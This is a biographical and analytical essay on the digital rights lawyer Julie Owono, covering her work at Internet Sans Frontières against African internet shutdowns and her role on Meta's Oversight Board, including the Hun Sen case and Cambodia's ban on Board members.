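# Julie Owono: digital rights lawyer and founding member of Meta's Oversight Board

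## Legal training, early writing and the rules she works with

Julie Owono (born 1986) is a Cameroonian and French lawyer who works on freedom of expression online. She is the executive director of Internet Sans Frontières (ISF, or Internet Without Borders), a Paris non-profit that defends free expression and privacy on the internet. She also sits on the Oversight Board, which reviews decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, about what users may post. Africanews' *Who controls Africa's digital voice* (2026), a report on a debate the broadcaster held that August, lists both roles.

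Her other posts are harder to establish, because most profiles of her reuse text that she or an employer supplied, and some are out of date. The Oversight Board's *Board Member Spotlight*, an undated interview, lists research affiliations with the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. The Berkman Klein Center's profile, which includes news up to January 2026, also lists her on the boards of four non-profits: the Committee to Protect Journalists, WITNESS, Meedan and the Dangerous Speech Project. The profiles disagree about Stanford. Just Security's *Julie Owono*, the author page of a law and policy journal that counts her among its editors, still lists her as head of the Content Policy & Society Lab and a fellow at the university. A Stanford Law School biography dated March 2024 calls her the lab's founder and describes the lab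 as "first incubated" at Stanford, which suggests that it had since left and that the Stanford titles are probably old.

### Education and legal practice

Owono grew up in several countries. According to Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy and civil society, she attended the Lycée Français Alexandre Dumas, a French school in Moscow, and speaks five languages. Stanford Engineering's podcast introduction, *Julie Owono*, connects her years in Cameroon and Russia with her view that every country sets its own standards for speech. The connection is plausible, though it comes from a publicity text written long after those years.

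She took a master's degree in international law at the Sorbonne. An early profile at Global Voices, a network of writers who report on blogs and social media around the world, describes her as an "aspiring lawyer" who was preparing for the bar exam and working as a consultant in international relations. She had already worked in Laos for the International Organization for Migration, so that job came before her legal practice. Stanford PACS's *Julie Owono* records her studies at the Paris Bar School, and the Berkman Klein Center adds that she practised at the Paris Bar. Neither gives dates or a field of practice, so it is unclear how long she practised. ISF's own undated biography calls her an *avocate*, the title that French law reserves for members of a bar.

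### Early journalism

Owono was writing for Global Voices by March 2011. Much of her work there was short digests of what bloggers and local news sites had published, but she also wrote longer articles. She covered the division of Mali and the wider crisis in the Sahel, the peace deal that the Central African Republic's government signed with rebels in January 2013, and the explosions at an ammunition depot in Brazzaville that killed at least 150 people in March 2012. She also wrote columns for Al Jazeera on politics, law and innovation in the Gulf of Guinea, the stretch of African coast that includes Nigeria, Cameroon and Gabon. Television channels such as France 24 and BBC World invited her on as an expert on the region.

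The internet was one of many subjects in Owono's early writing. *Latest posts by Julie Owono from March, 2011*, an archive page at Global Voices, includes an item on a registration demand that Cameroon's government planned to make of internet service providers, and another on the deletion of a Facebook fan page for Laurent Gbagbo, the president of Côte d'Ivoire, who was then refusing to leave office. That autumn she wrote about presidential spending in Gabon. When UNESCO lost its American and Israeli funding, Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, offered the agency $2 million. Owono's article, listed in *Julie Owono · November, 2011*, reported the response of Gabonese activists who wanted the public to look past the announcement. A week earlier she had compared the president's spending habits with the social conditions that Brazil's football team encountered when it came to Libreville for a friendly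 match.

By 2013 she was writing about jailed and exiled bloggers for Global Voices Advocacy, the free-expression arm of Global Voices. One was Enoh Meyomesse, a Cameroonian writer serving seven years for stealing and illegally selling gold. According to the article summary on her author page, *Julie Owono*, several organisations considered the trial illegitimate, and campaigners believed the authorities wanted to silence a man who had written about inequality and human rights abuses.

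Owono made a fuller legal argument in *Chad-Senegal*, an article about Makaila Nguébla that Global Voices Advocacy published on 18 May 2013. Nguébla, a Chadian, had lived in exile in Senegal for eight years and edited Makaila Info, a blog popular with Chadians at home and abroad. On 7 May Senegal's intelligence service arrested him in Dakar, and the authorities deported him to Guinea. Owono argued that the deportation broke the 1951 Refugee Convention, which Senegal had ratified. Under Article 32, a state may expel a refugee who is lawfully on its territory only for reasons of national security or public order. The state must follow due process, normally let the refugee present evidence and appeal, and allow reasonable time to find another country. Nguébla's lawyer said that no judge had approved the expulsion.

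Explaining the government's decision, a Senegalese minister had told Radio France Internationale that the country merely tolerated Nguébla's presence, on condition that he refrain from certain acts and statements. Owono inferred that he could have stayed if he had kept quiet, and that Senegal had therefore treated political writing as a threat to security or public order.

The rest of the article is about Chad, whose justice minister, Jean-Bernard Padaré, had visited Dakar days before the deportation, on 3 and 4 May, to sign a judicial cooperation agreement. Two other contributors to Makaila Info were in detention in Chad. One of them, Jean Laokolé, had written about an embezzlement inquiry at the ministry of land affairs, which Padaré used to run. Owono concluded that the expulsion was part of a Chadian campaign against online critics.

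The evidence for Chad's involvement was circumstantial, based on the timing of the visit and who stood to gain, but Human Rights Watch's *Senegal* (2013) gives it some independent support. Before expelling Nguébla, the Senegalese authorities had questioned him about his blogs and his correspondence with a journalist arrested in Chad, and the organisation's Africa director said the treatment seemed related to the Chadian crackdown. The legal argument is open to challenge because Article 32 protects refugees who are *lawfully* present, and a government that speaks of merely tolerating a refugee is preparing to dispute that his presence is lawful. Owono treated Nguébla's refugee status as certain. She also called him stateless because Chad had refused him a passport for eight years, but a person can lack a passport and still have a nationality.

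### Joining Internet Sans Frontières

An earlier version of the Nguébla article appeared on the website of Internet Sans Frontières (ISF), so Owono's connection with the organisation goes back at least to May 2013. *UPR Cameroon 2018*, which ISF and Access Now submitted to the United Nations review of Cameroon's human rights record, describes ISF as a non-profit under French law and a network of organisations. ISF promotes free expression, privacy and a web open to everyone without discrimination.

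Owono ran its Africa desk. In *Narrowing Cameroon's gender gap* (2015), a guest post for the Web Foundation, she wrote that she probably would not have found the job without the internet. She also mentioned Feowl, an open data project on power cuts that she had created and run in 2012 and 2013. The post argues that internet access can help Cameroonian women earn a living and take part in politics. It cites a 2012 study by Intel and Dalberg, which found that nearly 25 percent fewer women than men had internet access across the developing world, and nearly 45 percent fewer in sub-Saharan Africa. Owono praised Cameroon's government for naming patriarchal customs as a barrier, and judged its digital training for women a good start that needed to grow. Her evidence that women were already benefiting from access was anecdotal, and the full research results were still to come. She described a Facebook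 group of more than 7,000 women who advertised goods and looked for work, and a hairdresser who found clients through WhatsApp because it was cheaper than a website. These examples do explain why people can lose income as well as contact with others when WhatsApp is cut off.

It is uncertain when she became executive director. Global Voices Advocacy's *Netizen Report* still listed her as head of the Africa desk in September 2016. An undated note from Internet Sans Frontières calls her executive director in connection with a radio programme of 4 April 2017, but its writer may have used a title she acquired later. If she already held the title when the programme aired, she took over between September 2016 and April 2017.

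### The three-part test for limits on speech

Her work since then has dealt mainly with internet shutdowns and content moderation, two ways of controlling what people can say and read online. An internet shutdown is a deliberate cut in access to the internet or to particular services such as WhatsApp, usually ordered by a government and carried out by telecom operators. It can be limited to part of a country, as in January 2017, when Cameroon ordered a cut targeting its English-speaking regions. In its statement on that cut, the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of civil society groups, pointed to a 2016 resolution in which the UN Human Rights Council condemned measures that "intentionally prevent or disrupt" access to information online. In content moderation, a platform uses staff and automated systems to remove, restrict, label or leave up what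 users post. Owono said in her interview with the Oversight Board that moderation determines what information reaches people, whose voices are heard, and whether anyone can challenge a decision.

To judge either practice, she draws on Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty. The article protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information through any medium. A state may limit that freedom only if the limit meets three conditions. It must be set out in law clearly enough for people to know what is forbidden. It must serve one of the aims the article permits, which are protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and public morals. And it must be necessary for that aim. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, treats proportionality as part of necessity, although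 the article does not use the word "proportionate". The state must choose the least intrusive measure that would work, and it bears the burden of justifying the limit.

In an invented case, a false message spreads online a week before an election, saying that several polling stations have moved. The interior minister writes to all social networks, ordering them to delete every post that mentions polling stations until the vote is over.

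The order fails on legality, since a minister's letter is not a law and no user could have known of the ban in advance. If parliament then passed a clear statute in the same terms, its aim would be sound, because false directions can keep other people from voting. Its necessity would be more doubtful. The electoral commission could publish the correct list, and the networks could attach it to the false message; if that would be enough, the state has no need to delete anything. The statute would fail on proportionality in any case, because it would remove accurate directions and complaints about stations that opened late as well as the rumour. A law that let a court order the removal of only the false message, with a right of appeal, would be much more likely to meet these tests.

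Owono usually gives a shorter version. In the August 2026 debate, she said that companies should check every government request for legality, necessity and proportionality, principles she attributed to the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, rights groups, investors and academics. That list omits the requirement of a legitimate aim, which matters for some of her own examples. She criticised a 2013 law in Côte d'Ivoire that makes certain online criticism of the president a crime. The ban is written into law, so it may well pass the legality test. The better objection is that shielding a president from criticism is not a legitimate aim, even if a government presents it as protecting his reputation.

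Her other examples fit the short list better. She said a 2010 Cameroonian law makes it an offence to publish information online that one cannot prove to be true. Someone who honestly reports what they saw at a protest may have no proof, so the law covers far more than deliberate lies. Meta temporarily restricted the accounts of Maria Sarungi Tsehai, a Tanzanian activist, after a request linked to the Tanzanian authorities. This raises the issue of proportionality, and Owono asked whether a company can take down a whole account because its owner disagreed with how an election was run. Owono (2017), in *Regional Internet Blackout In Cameroon*, objected that the authorities had presented no judge's authorisation for the shutdown, which is a point about legality.

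### The UN Guiding Principles and private companies

Only states can join the Covenant, so it does not bind Meta or the telecom operators that carry out shutdowns. The standard for companies is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the political scientist John Ruggie drafted and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011.

The principles have three pillars, called protect, respect and remedy. States must protect people against human rights abuses by businesses, through laws, regulators and courts. Companies must respect human rights, which means avoiding harm and dealing with harm linked to their products. They must also do what the principles call due diligence, which means looking for risks to people, acting on them, checking whether the action worked and reporting on it. People whose rights a company has harmed must have access to a remedy, through the courts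 or a complaints procedure, which the company itself may run.

The company's responsibility applies even where the state neglects its own duty. This matters a good deal in the countries where ISF works, if Owono's account of them is right. In Adweknow's *Interview with Julie Owono, Executive Director of Internet Without Borders*, from 2018 or later, she said that African states had left $400 million unused in funds meant to extend internet access, and that large American companies were filling the gap under almost no obligations. Her example was Free Basics, a Facebook service that offered free access to part of the web. Facebook and its telecom partners chose which part, without explaining how.

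Under the principles, a company facing a conflict between local law and human rights should look for ways to honour those rights as far as it can. An operator that receives a shutdown order might demand it in writing, question its legal basis, apply it as narrowly as possible and tell customers what is happening. The principles are not a treaty and are not enforceable by themselves. Unless a national law makes them binding, a company that ignores them mainly risks bad publicity and worried investors.

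ISF responded by making the publicity more precise. Owono described a partnership with an index that scores internet and telecom companies on governance, freedom of expression and privacy. ISF wanted to adapt the index for African countries, and she presented it as a way to apply the UN principles to digital companies and help them improve. ISF had also studied the telecom company Orange's terms of use in Senegal to see whether they respected privacy and free expression. A ranking can embarrass a company into changing its policies, but it doesn't compensate customers who have already lost service.

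Both sets of rules are relevant when a platform deletes a post. Under the Guiding Principles, companies should respect internationally recognised rights, including the free expression that the Covenant protects. A platform that accepts this has reason to apply the three-part test to its own removals, with its published rules in place of the law. The test fits platforms imperfectly, because a platform may want to remove a post that advertisers dislike, and satisfying advertisers is not one of the aims listed in Article 19. Remedy was the weakest part of the arrangement when Owono started out. She told the Oversight Board that at ISF she had spent years documenting cases that included activists who lost their accounts "with no recourse", and she gave that experience as a reason for joining the Board.

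## Campaigns against internet shutdowns in Africa

ISF's best-documented campaign was against the shutdown in Cameroon's two English-speaking regions, the North-West and South-West, from January to April 2017. People there had been protesting since November 2016 against what they saw as marginalisation by the French-speaking central government. On 16 January the government banned two of the movements leading the protests, and the internet went down the following evening. About 20 percent of Cameroonians lost their connection, according to MIT Technology Review's *Cameroon's Internet Outage Is Draining Its Economy*, and about four weeks later the government had still made no official statement. ISF therefore had to prove that someone had ordered the shutdown before it could argue that the order was illegal.

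### Evidence from networks and operators

Owono's report for Internet Sans Frontières (ISF), dated 20 January 2017, began with measurements. Dyn, a company that tracks internet performance, had noticed disruption on the 17th. Graphs of routing activity, meaning the paths that data take between networks, showed a sudden drop at 8.45 that evening, in one case to less than half the usual level. The whole country went offline overnight, and then service returned everywhere except the two English-speaking regions. ISF thought the national outage was a side effect of the technical work needed to isolate those regions. That is plausible, but routing data can only show that a network disappeared, not who switched it off.

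ISF relied on the operators for that. It obtained a recording in which a man identified as Chris Maroleng, an executive of the South African company MTN, said that the government had sent MTN "a written instruction" to interrupt service. The government based the order on MTN's operating licence and applied it to areas where it feared for national security. The man added that the government had asked MTN for customer data. Vodafone told ISF that its Cameroonian partner had received no direct order, and Orange Cameroon had not yet replied.

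The recording is the most useful item because it explains both the regional pattern and why the companies obeyed. An operator that defies an order issued under its licence may lose the right to trade. On its own the recording would be weak evidence, since its origin and the speaker's identity are hard to check. Better confirmation came later, when ISF, Access Now and other groups asked Orange's parent company to explain the shutdown and it replied that Orange Cameroon had obeyed national law. ISF recorded the reply in *Digital Rights in Sub Saharan Africa* (2018), a study it released under its English name, Internet Without Borders.

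ISF also signed an open letter to President Paul Biya and two ministers, along with Access Now, PEN International and others. The signatories warned that a shutdown hides arrests and violence from outside scrutiny. Internet Sans Frontières (2017) reported that lawyers and demonstrators were by then appearing before a military court on terrorism charges.

### The cost estimate

With Access Now's help, ISF estimated that the first 15 days of the shutdown had cost $723,000. News outlets including the BBC and Quartz repeated the figure. Africanews' *The internet cut in Cameroon is very expensive* (2017) also gave it as 675,000 euros or 44 million CFA francs. At the fixed rate of about 656 francs to the euro, the sum in francs should be about 443 million.

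Dividing $723,000 by 15 gives $48,200 a day, or between $4.48 million and $4.53 million for the whole shutdown, which groups variously count as 93 or 94 days. The "at least $4.5M" in Access Now's *Internet Connectivity in the Republic of Cameroon* (2017) very probably comes from this calculation. ISF and 16 other organisations signed that open letter when the government cut the internet again that October. The letter's footnotes cite Owono's report of 20 January and a 2016 Brookings Institution paper, but both predate the end of the shutdown in April, so neither can have contained a total for it. Media Defence, a legal charity that supported a court case over the shutdown, gives a much lower total of $1.4 million. That would cover 29 days at ISF's daily rate, so it may be an interim figure that nobody updated.

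ISF took its method from Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016), which Facebook commissioned. Deloitte started from earlier research on 14 countries, in which a doubling of mobile data use raised annual growth in GDP per person by an average of 0.5 percentage points. It assumed that cutting mobile data to zero would do equal damage in the other direction, and spread the annual effect evenly over the year:

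mobile loss per person per day = (growth effect ÷ 365) × GDP per person

It then added a loss for fixed lines, using separate estimates of how strongly GDP responds to fixed lines (0.088) and mobile lines (0.063):

fixed loss = mobile loss × (0.088 ÷ 0.063) × (the country's fixed broadband penetration ÷ the average in the research sample)

For countries with low connectivity and an average GDP of $6,000 per person, the mobile part is about $0.4 million a day for every 10 million people. Cameroon then had about 24 million people and a GDP of roughly $1,400 per person. Scaling the mobile figure to that income, and to the fifth of the population who lost access, gives about $45,000 a day. That is close to ISF's rate, so ISF seems to have applied the method sensibly.

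It is less clear that the method suits Cameroon. The growth effects date from 2005 to 2010, and the low-connectivity countries used to estimate them include Mexico, South Africa and India. Deloitte thought its figures might be too high for very short cuts, since people can postpone some business for a day or two. It expected long shutdowns to do much more damage as companies lost confidence and stopped investing. Multiplying a daily rate by 94 ignores this effect of duration. The method also doesn't account for shutdowns that affect only part of a country. Customers may switch to suppliers in other regions, which hurts local firms badly but barely changes national GDP. Silicon Mountain, a cluster of technology start-ups in Buea, the capital of the South-West, faced this risk. The $4.5 million is therefore a rough, probably low guess at lost national output. It does not measure what businesses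 in the two regions lost, although news reports described the original estimate that way.

### The case before the Constitutional Council

On 17 and 20 April 2017 Veritas Law Offices, a Cameroonian firm working with Media Defence, filed two suits against the state, the national operator Camtel and several telecom companies. Internet access returned on 20 April. According to Media Defence, the president ordered it restored within hours of the constitutional challenge. Access Now (2018) thought the timing deserved investigation but did not know why the government had relented. ISF's evidence and letters may have added to the pressure, but nothing connects them directly to the decision.

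ISF and Access Now filed the friend-of-the-court brief, in which outsiders offer judges legal arguments, on 19 January 2018, nine months after the first shutdown ended. A ruling was still worth having because the government had by then imposed a second shutdown, which lasted until March 2018, and the plaintiffs wanted an order that would keep the internet on.

The two organisations argued that the first shutdown had failed every part of the three-part test. On legality, Access Now's general counsel, Peter Micek, said the government had issued the order through flawed procedures. On necessity, according to Internet Sans Frontières' summary of the brief, they argued that the government was responding directly to the Anglophone protests, apparently to stifle dissent, and that international law never allows a state to restrict speech to suppress calls for democratic rights. This is an objection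 to the government's aim, and judges would have to reject the official explanation to uphold it. The government had told operators that it feared for national security, which is a permitted aim, and a cautious court might have accepted that.

The proportionality argument does not depend on motive. The brief used questions the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights set out in a case from Zimbabwe, including whether a less restrictive alternative existed, whether the decision was procedurally fair and whether there were safeguards against abuse. Cameroon's order is weak on all three. The state could have prosecuted people who incited violence. Instead it cut off two whole regions for three months, including banks, clinics and people who had never protested, and showed no judge's authorisation. The brief also relied on the African Charter's protection of free expression and on economic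 and social rights.

No court ruled on these arguments in the case where ISF had filed them. The Supreme Court was standing in for the Constitutional Council, which had no members yet. According to Access Now (2018), the court lost the paperwork, later acknowledged receiving it and never scheduled a hearing. Biya appointed the council's 11 members in February 2018, and the lawyers filed a new suit. Access Now filed another brief, apparently without ISF, that added the experiences of teachers, doctors and web designers. The new case had reached preliminary hearings by August 2018, but no final ruling seems to have followed.

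Owono had hoped for a decision that would influence the rest of Central Africa, where she said every government had used shutdowns for political reasons in 2016 and 2017. But in March 2026 Gabon's Constitutional Court declared a challenge to a social media suspension inadmissible and sent the four complainants to the administrative courts, according to EU SEE's *Gabon Constitutional Court Rejects Challenge to Social Media Shutdown* (2026). Similar claims have been more successful in West Africa. The ECOWAS Court of Justice's *ECOWAS Court Finds Senegal in Violation of Freedom of Expression* reports a judgment against Senegal over its shutdowns in June and July 2023. Cameroon does not belong to ECOWAS, the West African bloc, so its citizens cannot sue their government in that court. People in Cameroon's North-West and South-West again reported shutdowns and severe slowdowns before the October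 2025 election, according to CADE's *Cameroon faces renewed internet disruptions*.

### The social media block in Chad

Chad's government blocked social media and messaging apps for 472 days, from 28 March 2018 to July 2019, but left most of the internet running. President Idriss Déby ordered the block, officially for security reasons. It coincided with protests and with constitutional changes that could keep him in power until 2033. ISF learned of the block from correspondents who could no longer open Facebook, Twitter, WhatsApp or Viber through the two main operators. Its partners OONI and NetBlocks, which monitor internet disruptions, confirmed it with technical measurements. The Internet Society, a non-profit that records shutdowns, is more cautious about the measurements because OONI had very few tests from Chad and Facebook Messenger still worked on one network on four days in April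 2018.

ISF launched an international campaign ten months into the block. In *International Campaign to Bring Back Internet in Chad*, ISF announced demonstrations in Paris and N'Djamena on 19 January 2019 and monthly actions until June. The hashtag, #Maalla_Gatétou, is Chadian Arabic for "why did you cut". The campaign was also about data prices. ISF said that earlier pressure from its Chadian branch had brought the price of a gigabyte down from 12,000 to 7,000 CFA francs, but it offered no evidence that this pressure was why the operators cut prices.

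ISF also raised a fund that paid for mobile data and virtual private networks (VPNs) for journalists, activists and human rights defenders. VPNs route users' traffic through a server elsewhere, so the local operator cannot see which services they use. The fund reached its target in March with 1,500 euros from Top10VPN, a VPN review website, according to Internet Without Borders' *VPN Access and Conference* (2019). For the anniversary of the block, ISF and its partners scheduled a round table in N'Djamena for officials, companies and civil society. By then, two court cases, submissions to the UN and letters to UN and African Union experts had failed to persuade the government to end the block.

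The VPNs were the campaign's clearest practical benefit because they let some people get around the block. It is unclear how many people received one. They did not solve the problem for everyone, as the Internet Society reports that some online traders stopped working and others gave up part of their profit to pay for VPNs.

In African Arguments' *Chad social media ban reaches one-year mark* (2019), Owono suggested that Western powers were reluctant to criticise Déby because they needed Chad in the fight against Islamist militants. France had recently bombed Chadian rebels at his request. Cameroon, another security partner, restricted the internet for 240 days in 2017 and 2018 and also received little criticism. Both examples fit her explanation, but courts mattered too. When Zimbabwe cut the internet in early 2019, its judges quickly ordered the government to restore it, while the two court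 cases in Chad produced no such result.

It is unknown why the block ended. In press reports reposted under the Internet Without Borders announcement, activists said only that lawsuits and international campaigns might have helped. The timing adds little support for this, since the block continued for more than three months after the anniversary events.

Economic losses are another possible reason, but estimates for Chad differ widely. The Internet Society gives $100 million, while DW's *Telecoms firms trapped in internet shutdowns* (2019) reports more than $200 million, based on a NetBlocks calculator designed to include unregistered traders. Even the lower figure, about $212,000 a day, is more than four times ISF's rate for Cameroon, although Chad blocked only some services and fewer than one in ten Chadians were online. Different methods probably explain most of this gap, so the two countries'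 totals should not be compared.

### Orange in Senegal and Safaricom in Kenya

Because shutdowns depend on telecom operators, ISF also studied what two of them promise their customers. It used Ranking Digital Rights' Corporate Accountability Index, which it hoped to adapt for Africa. The index has 35 indicators of what companies disclose: 6 on governance, 11 on freedom of expression and 18 on privacy. ISF applied nine of them. Three covered whether people can find and understand the terms of service (F1), how they learn of changes (F2) and how the company enforces its rules (F3). Five covered privacy policies and the collection and sharing of data (P1 to P5), and one covered security oversight (P13). ISF looked only at prepaid services, which almost all customers of both companies used.

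ISF had first planned to investigate whether the operators favoured some content over the rest, as Facebook's Free Basics does. But neither operator did this when the study came out, and shutdowns had become more urgent, so ISF focused on shutdowns.

Orange Senegal published no terms for its prepaid services, so there was nothing to assess under F2 and F3. It had a privacy policy for its website but none for its mobile service, even though Senegalese law requires companies to inform people when they collect personal data. Safaricom's terms were easy to find but vague. They let the company withdraw a service without notice, or suspend customers whose calls or data were, in its "sole opinion", illegal, indecent or a nuisance. The terms were not available in Swahili. Safaricom's staff argued that ordinary people find standard Swahili harder to read than English, but the company offered its SIM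 registration form in both languages.

The European parent companies did better at home on terms and privacy, as their scores in the 2017 index show:

| Indicator | Orange, France | Orange Senegal | Vodafone, UK | Safaricom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to terms of service (F1) | 67% | No prepaid terms online | 83% | Online, not in Swahili |
| Access to privacy policy (P1) | 100% | None for mobile service | 100% | A paragraph in the terms |
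| Network shutdowns (F10) | 13% | No procedure published | 38% | No procedure published |

ISF included the shutdown indicator, F10, as background. The contrast between Europe and Africa is weakest on this indicator because the parent companies also disclosed little at home.

The study was a trial run, and ISF predicted how the subsidiaries would score without giving them full scores. The two companies, chosen partly because their parents were already in the index, cannot represent all of Africa. The parents also did not fully control these subsidiaries. Orange held 42 percent of its Senegalese business, and Vodafone and its subsidiary Vodacom together held 40 percent of Safaricom, while the Senegalese and Kenyan states were large shareholders. A more basic limit is that the index measures disclosure, so an operator could publish excellent terms and still obey an unlawful order.

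Sonatel, which runs Orange Senegal, complained that the report imposed "European habits" on an African context. In *New research shows that telecommunications companies in sub-Saharan Africa lack transparency*, Owono (2018) answered that privacy and free expression are universal norms. She could have made a stronger reply by citing Senegal's own data protection law. She also praised Orange's business in Côte d'Ivoire for organising a masterclass on privacy after the report came out. This was a small step by a different subsidiary, and the report may not have prompted it.

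The study has no named author. Owono, who led ISF at the time, promoted the findings on the Ranking Digital Rights website and discussed them in an interview with the French broadcaster RFI, according to Digital Watch's *Telecom firms giving Africans fewer digital rights than Europeans*. How much of the research or writing she did is unknown.

### Cybercrime laws and company compliance

In the August 2026 debate on Africanews, Owono spoke more about governments punishing individuals than about their cutting off whole populations. Africa has almost 650 million internet users, she said, up from about 450 million ten years ago, and governments are using laws supposedly meant to protect these users to arrest them for what they say. Besides the Ivorian and Cameroonian speech laws, she mentioned Junior Ngombe, an activist whom the Cameroonian authorities arrested after he used a TikTok livestream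 to encourage people to vote in the 2025 presidential election. In Tanzania, she said, internet restrictions and arrests of government critics had both accompanied periods of political tension.

CIPESA's *Cybercrime Laws False News Offences and Online Expression in Africa*, a brief by an African internet policy centre, independently supports her argument. It accepts that governments face real online harms, but finds that they have often used vaguely defined offences against journalists, activists and opposition figures. ISF's 2018 study had already described an earlier case, in which Senegal took four young people to court in 2017 for sharing a doctored image of President Macky Sall in a WhatsApp group. Owono said such prosecutions were increasing, which may well be true, but her examples cannot establish a trend without figures for earlier years.

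She also argued that technology companies increasingly grant government requests to remove content or restrict accounts, sometimes without enough scrutiny. Meta's restriction of Maria Sarungi Tsehai's accounts is one example, but it doesn't show how common the problem is. The methods ISF used in Cameroon are of little use for detecting such cases. Outsiders can detect when a whole region loses its connection, but they usually depend on the company to reveal whether a government asked it to restrict someone's account.

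## Her role on Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board can put questions to Meta and expect answers. Meta, then called Facebook, announced the Board in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and the company's failures over hate speech in Myanmar had damaged public trust. In May 2020 it named the first 20 members, including Owono.

### Appointment and reasons for joining

Owono was then a fellow at the Berkman Klein Center. She had moderated a panel discussion about the project that February, according to the Center's *BKC Community Members Named to Facebook's Oversight Board*. Meta appointed the original members, but the Board later began recruiting its own. Paolo Carozza, one of its first recruits and now a co-chair, described the change in Ctrl-Alt-Speech's *Five Years of the Oversight Board, from Experiment to Essential Institution*, a January 2026 podcast episode that the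 Board sponsored.

Besides her experience at ISF with activists who had lost their accounts, Owono gave the Oversight Board two other reasons for joining. She wanted to show that independent accountability could work in a system that had none, including for users whose circumstances are "too often invisible in Silicon Valley policy rooms". She also thinks platforms have become a kind of transnational legal order, and she preferred to work on it from the inside. On the podcast she added that social media had given her a voice and opportunities as a foreign student in France, and that she wanted others to have the same chance.

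In another podcast interview, Wonks and War Rooms' *Meta Oversight Board with Julie Owono* (2023), Owono described a more practical attraction of the Board. She said ISF had made countless recommendations to companies, often without any follow-up. Meta has to respond publicly to the Board's recommendations.

### How the Board decides a case

The Board takes cases from users, who can appeal Meta's decision on a post they wrote or reported, and from Meta, which can refer cases it finds difficult. Users had submitted more than 2 million appeals by March 2023. The Board decides about 60 cases a year, so most people who appeal never get a ruling.

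A rotating committee of five or six members chooses the cases. Owono told Wonks and War Rooms that the committee looks for recurring problems that affect many users and bring human rights into conflict, and that it tries to cover a range of regions and rules. A five-member panel then prepares the decision. The Board invites public comments, commissions research and sends Meta written questions. The panel compares the post with Meta's rules and values, then applies human rights law, mainly through the three-part test. A majority of the whole Board must approve the result. The process normally takes up to 90 days, but the Board can decide an expedited case within 30.

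The ruling decides whether the post stays up, and Meta must carry it out. Meta must also consider whether it can apply the ruling to identical posts in a similar context. The Board usually adds recommendations about Meta's wider rules. Meta has 60 days to respond to these and may refuse them.

The Board does not name the five members of each panel, and its decisions don't necessarily reflect every member's personal views, so no ruling can be credited to Owono. When she talks about cases from Ethiopia or Iran, she is describing the Board's work, and her own part in it is unknown.

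### The Hun Sen case

On 9 January 2023, Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, streamed a speech of an hour and 41 minutes on his Facebook page, which had about 14 million followers. Opponents had accused his party of stealing votes in the 2022 local elections. He told them to choose between the legal system and "a bat", and threatened to gather party supporters to beat them up. The video received about 600,000 views.

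According to the Oversight Board's *Cambodian prime minister* (2023), three users reported the video, but Meta's automated systems closed the reports without showing them to a person. When the users appealed, two human reviewers found no violation. Meta's policy specialists concluded that the speech did break the rule against threats of violence, but they left the video up under the newsworthiness allowance, an exception for posts whose public interest outweighs the risk of harm. One user appealed to the Board, and Meta separately referred the case.

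The Board received 18 public comments, 11 of them from the United States and Canada. It also heard directly from civil society representatives, and Meta answered all 15 of its written questions. One comment came from the Dangerous Speech Project, where Owono is now a board member. It is unclear whether she had joined the project by 2023 or sat on the Oversight Board's panel. One drawback of anonymous panels is that outsiders cannot check for such overlaps.

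Meta argued for leaving the video up because Cambodians needed to know what their leader was threatening, especially as local media had not reported it. The Board answered that Hun Sen had made his own threats more newsworthy by suppressing the press, and that Meta should not reward him for it. It also thought journalists could report the threats without Meta giving him a platform to make them. The first point is persuasive, but the second is less so in Cambodia, where a month after the speech the government closed Voice of Democracy, one of the outlets that had reported the threats.

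On the three-part test, the Board found that the rule against threats was clear, that protecting people's lives and safety was a legitimate aim, and that no measure milder than removal would be enough. It also found that Meta should suspend Hun Sen's accounts, because deleting one video would not prevent the next threat. The reasoning for suspension is weaker on legality, because Meta's policy on suspending public figures applied during "ongoing violence or civil unrest" without defining either term. The Board decided that the policy covered years of state repression, then recommended that Meta rewrite it to make that clear.

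The only binding order was to remove the video, and Meta complied. Meta gave its answers to the six recommendations on 28 August 2023, in Meta's *Video of a Speech from the Cambodian Prime Minister* (2023):

| Recommendation | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| Suspend Hun Sen's Facebook page and Instagram account for at least six months | Refused |
| Extend the policy on public figures to cover continuing threats from a government | Refused |
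| Exclude direct incitement to violence from the newsworthiness allowance | Assessing feasibility |
| Always give priority to human review of possible incitement by heads of state and senior officials | Assessing feasibility |
| Improve the review of long videos | Accepted in part |
| Explain publicly any action against the accounts of heads of state and senior officials | Accepted in part, case by case |

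Meta said that its policy on public figures was for temporary crises, and that using it against long-term repression could lead to indefinite suspensions. This concern was reasonable, as the Board itself had criticised the indefinite suspension of Donald Trump. But Meta also decided that Cambodia was not in crisis, partly by asking whether human rights had become significantly worse than the country's baseline. That test can exclude a country whose government has been equally repressive for decades.

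### The Cambodian ban

Hun Sen deactivated his Facebook page himself before Meta answered, and moved to Telegram and TikTok. On 4 July 2023 Cambodia's foreign ministry declared 22 members of the Board *persona non grata* and gave any who were in the country 48 hours to leave. None of them represented Meta's management. The Phnom Penh Post printed the names, including Owono's.

The ministry called the recommendation political and accused the Board of interfering in Cambodia's affairs. According to Radio Free Asia's *Cambodia declares Meta oversight board members 'persona non grata'*, the Board had never before told Meta to shut down a government leader's account. Hun Sen said the members would be unable to enter Cambodia "for their whole life", Thai PBS World reported.

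Hun Sen was back on Facebook by 20 July, days before an election in which his party faced no serious opposition. After Meta declined to suspend him, Cambodia said the company could continue operating there but kept the ban on the Board's members, according to Radio Free Asia's *Meta rejects its oversight board's advice to suspend Hun Sen's Facebook account*. Michael McConnell, another of the barred members, told VOA that Meta was failing to keep its platforms from contributing to the harm.

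Owono was banned because she belonged to the Board, so the ban does not indicate her view of the case. Anonymous panels can make it harder for a government to single out the people who prepared a decision, but Cambodia avoided that difficulty by banning every Board member.

### Her defence of the Board

Owono wishes people knew that the Board's rulings bind Meta and that Meta has complied with them. She told the Oversight Board that anyone who calls it "a PR exercise" misunderstands how it works. Stanford law professor Douek (2024) writes in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* that the decisions "technically bind no one", because they have force only while Meta agrees.

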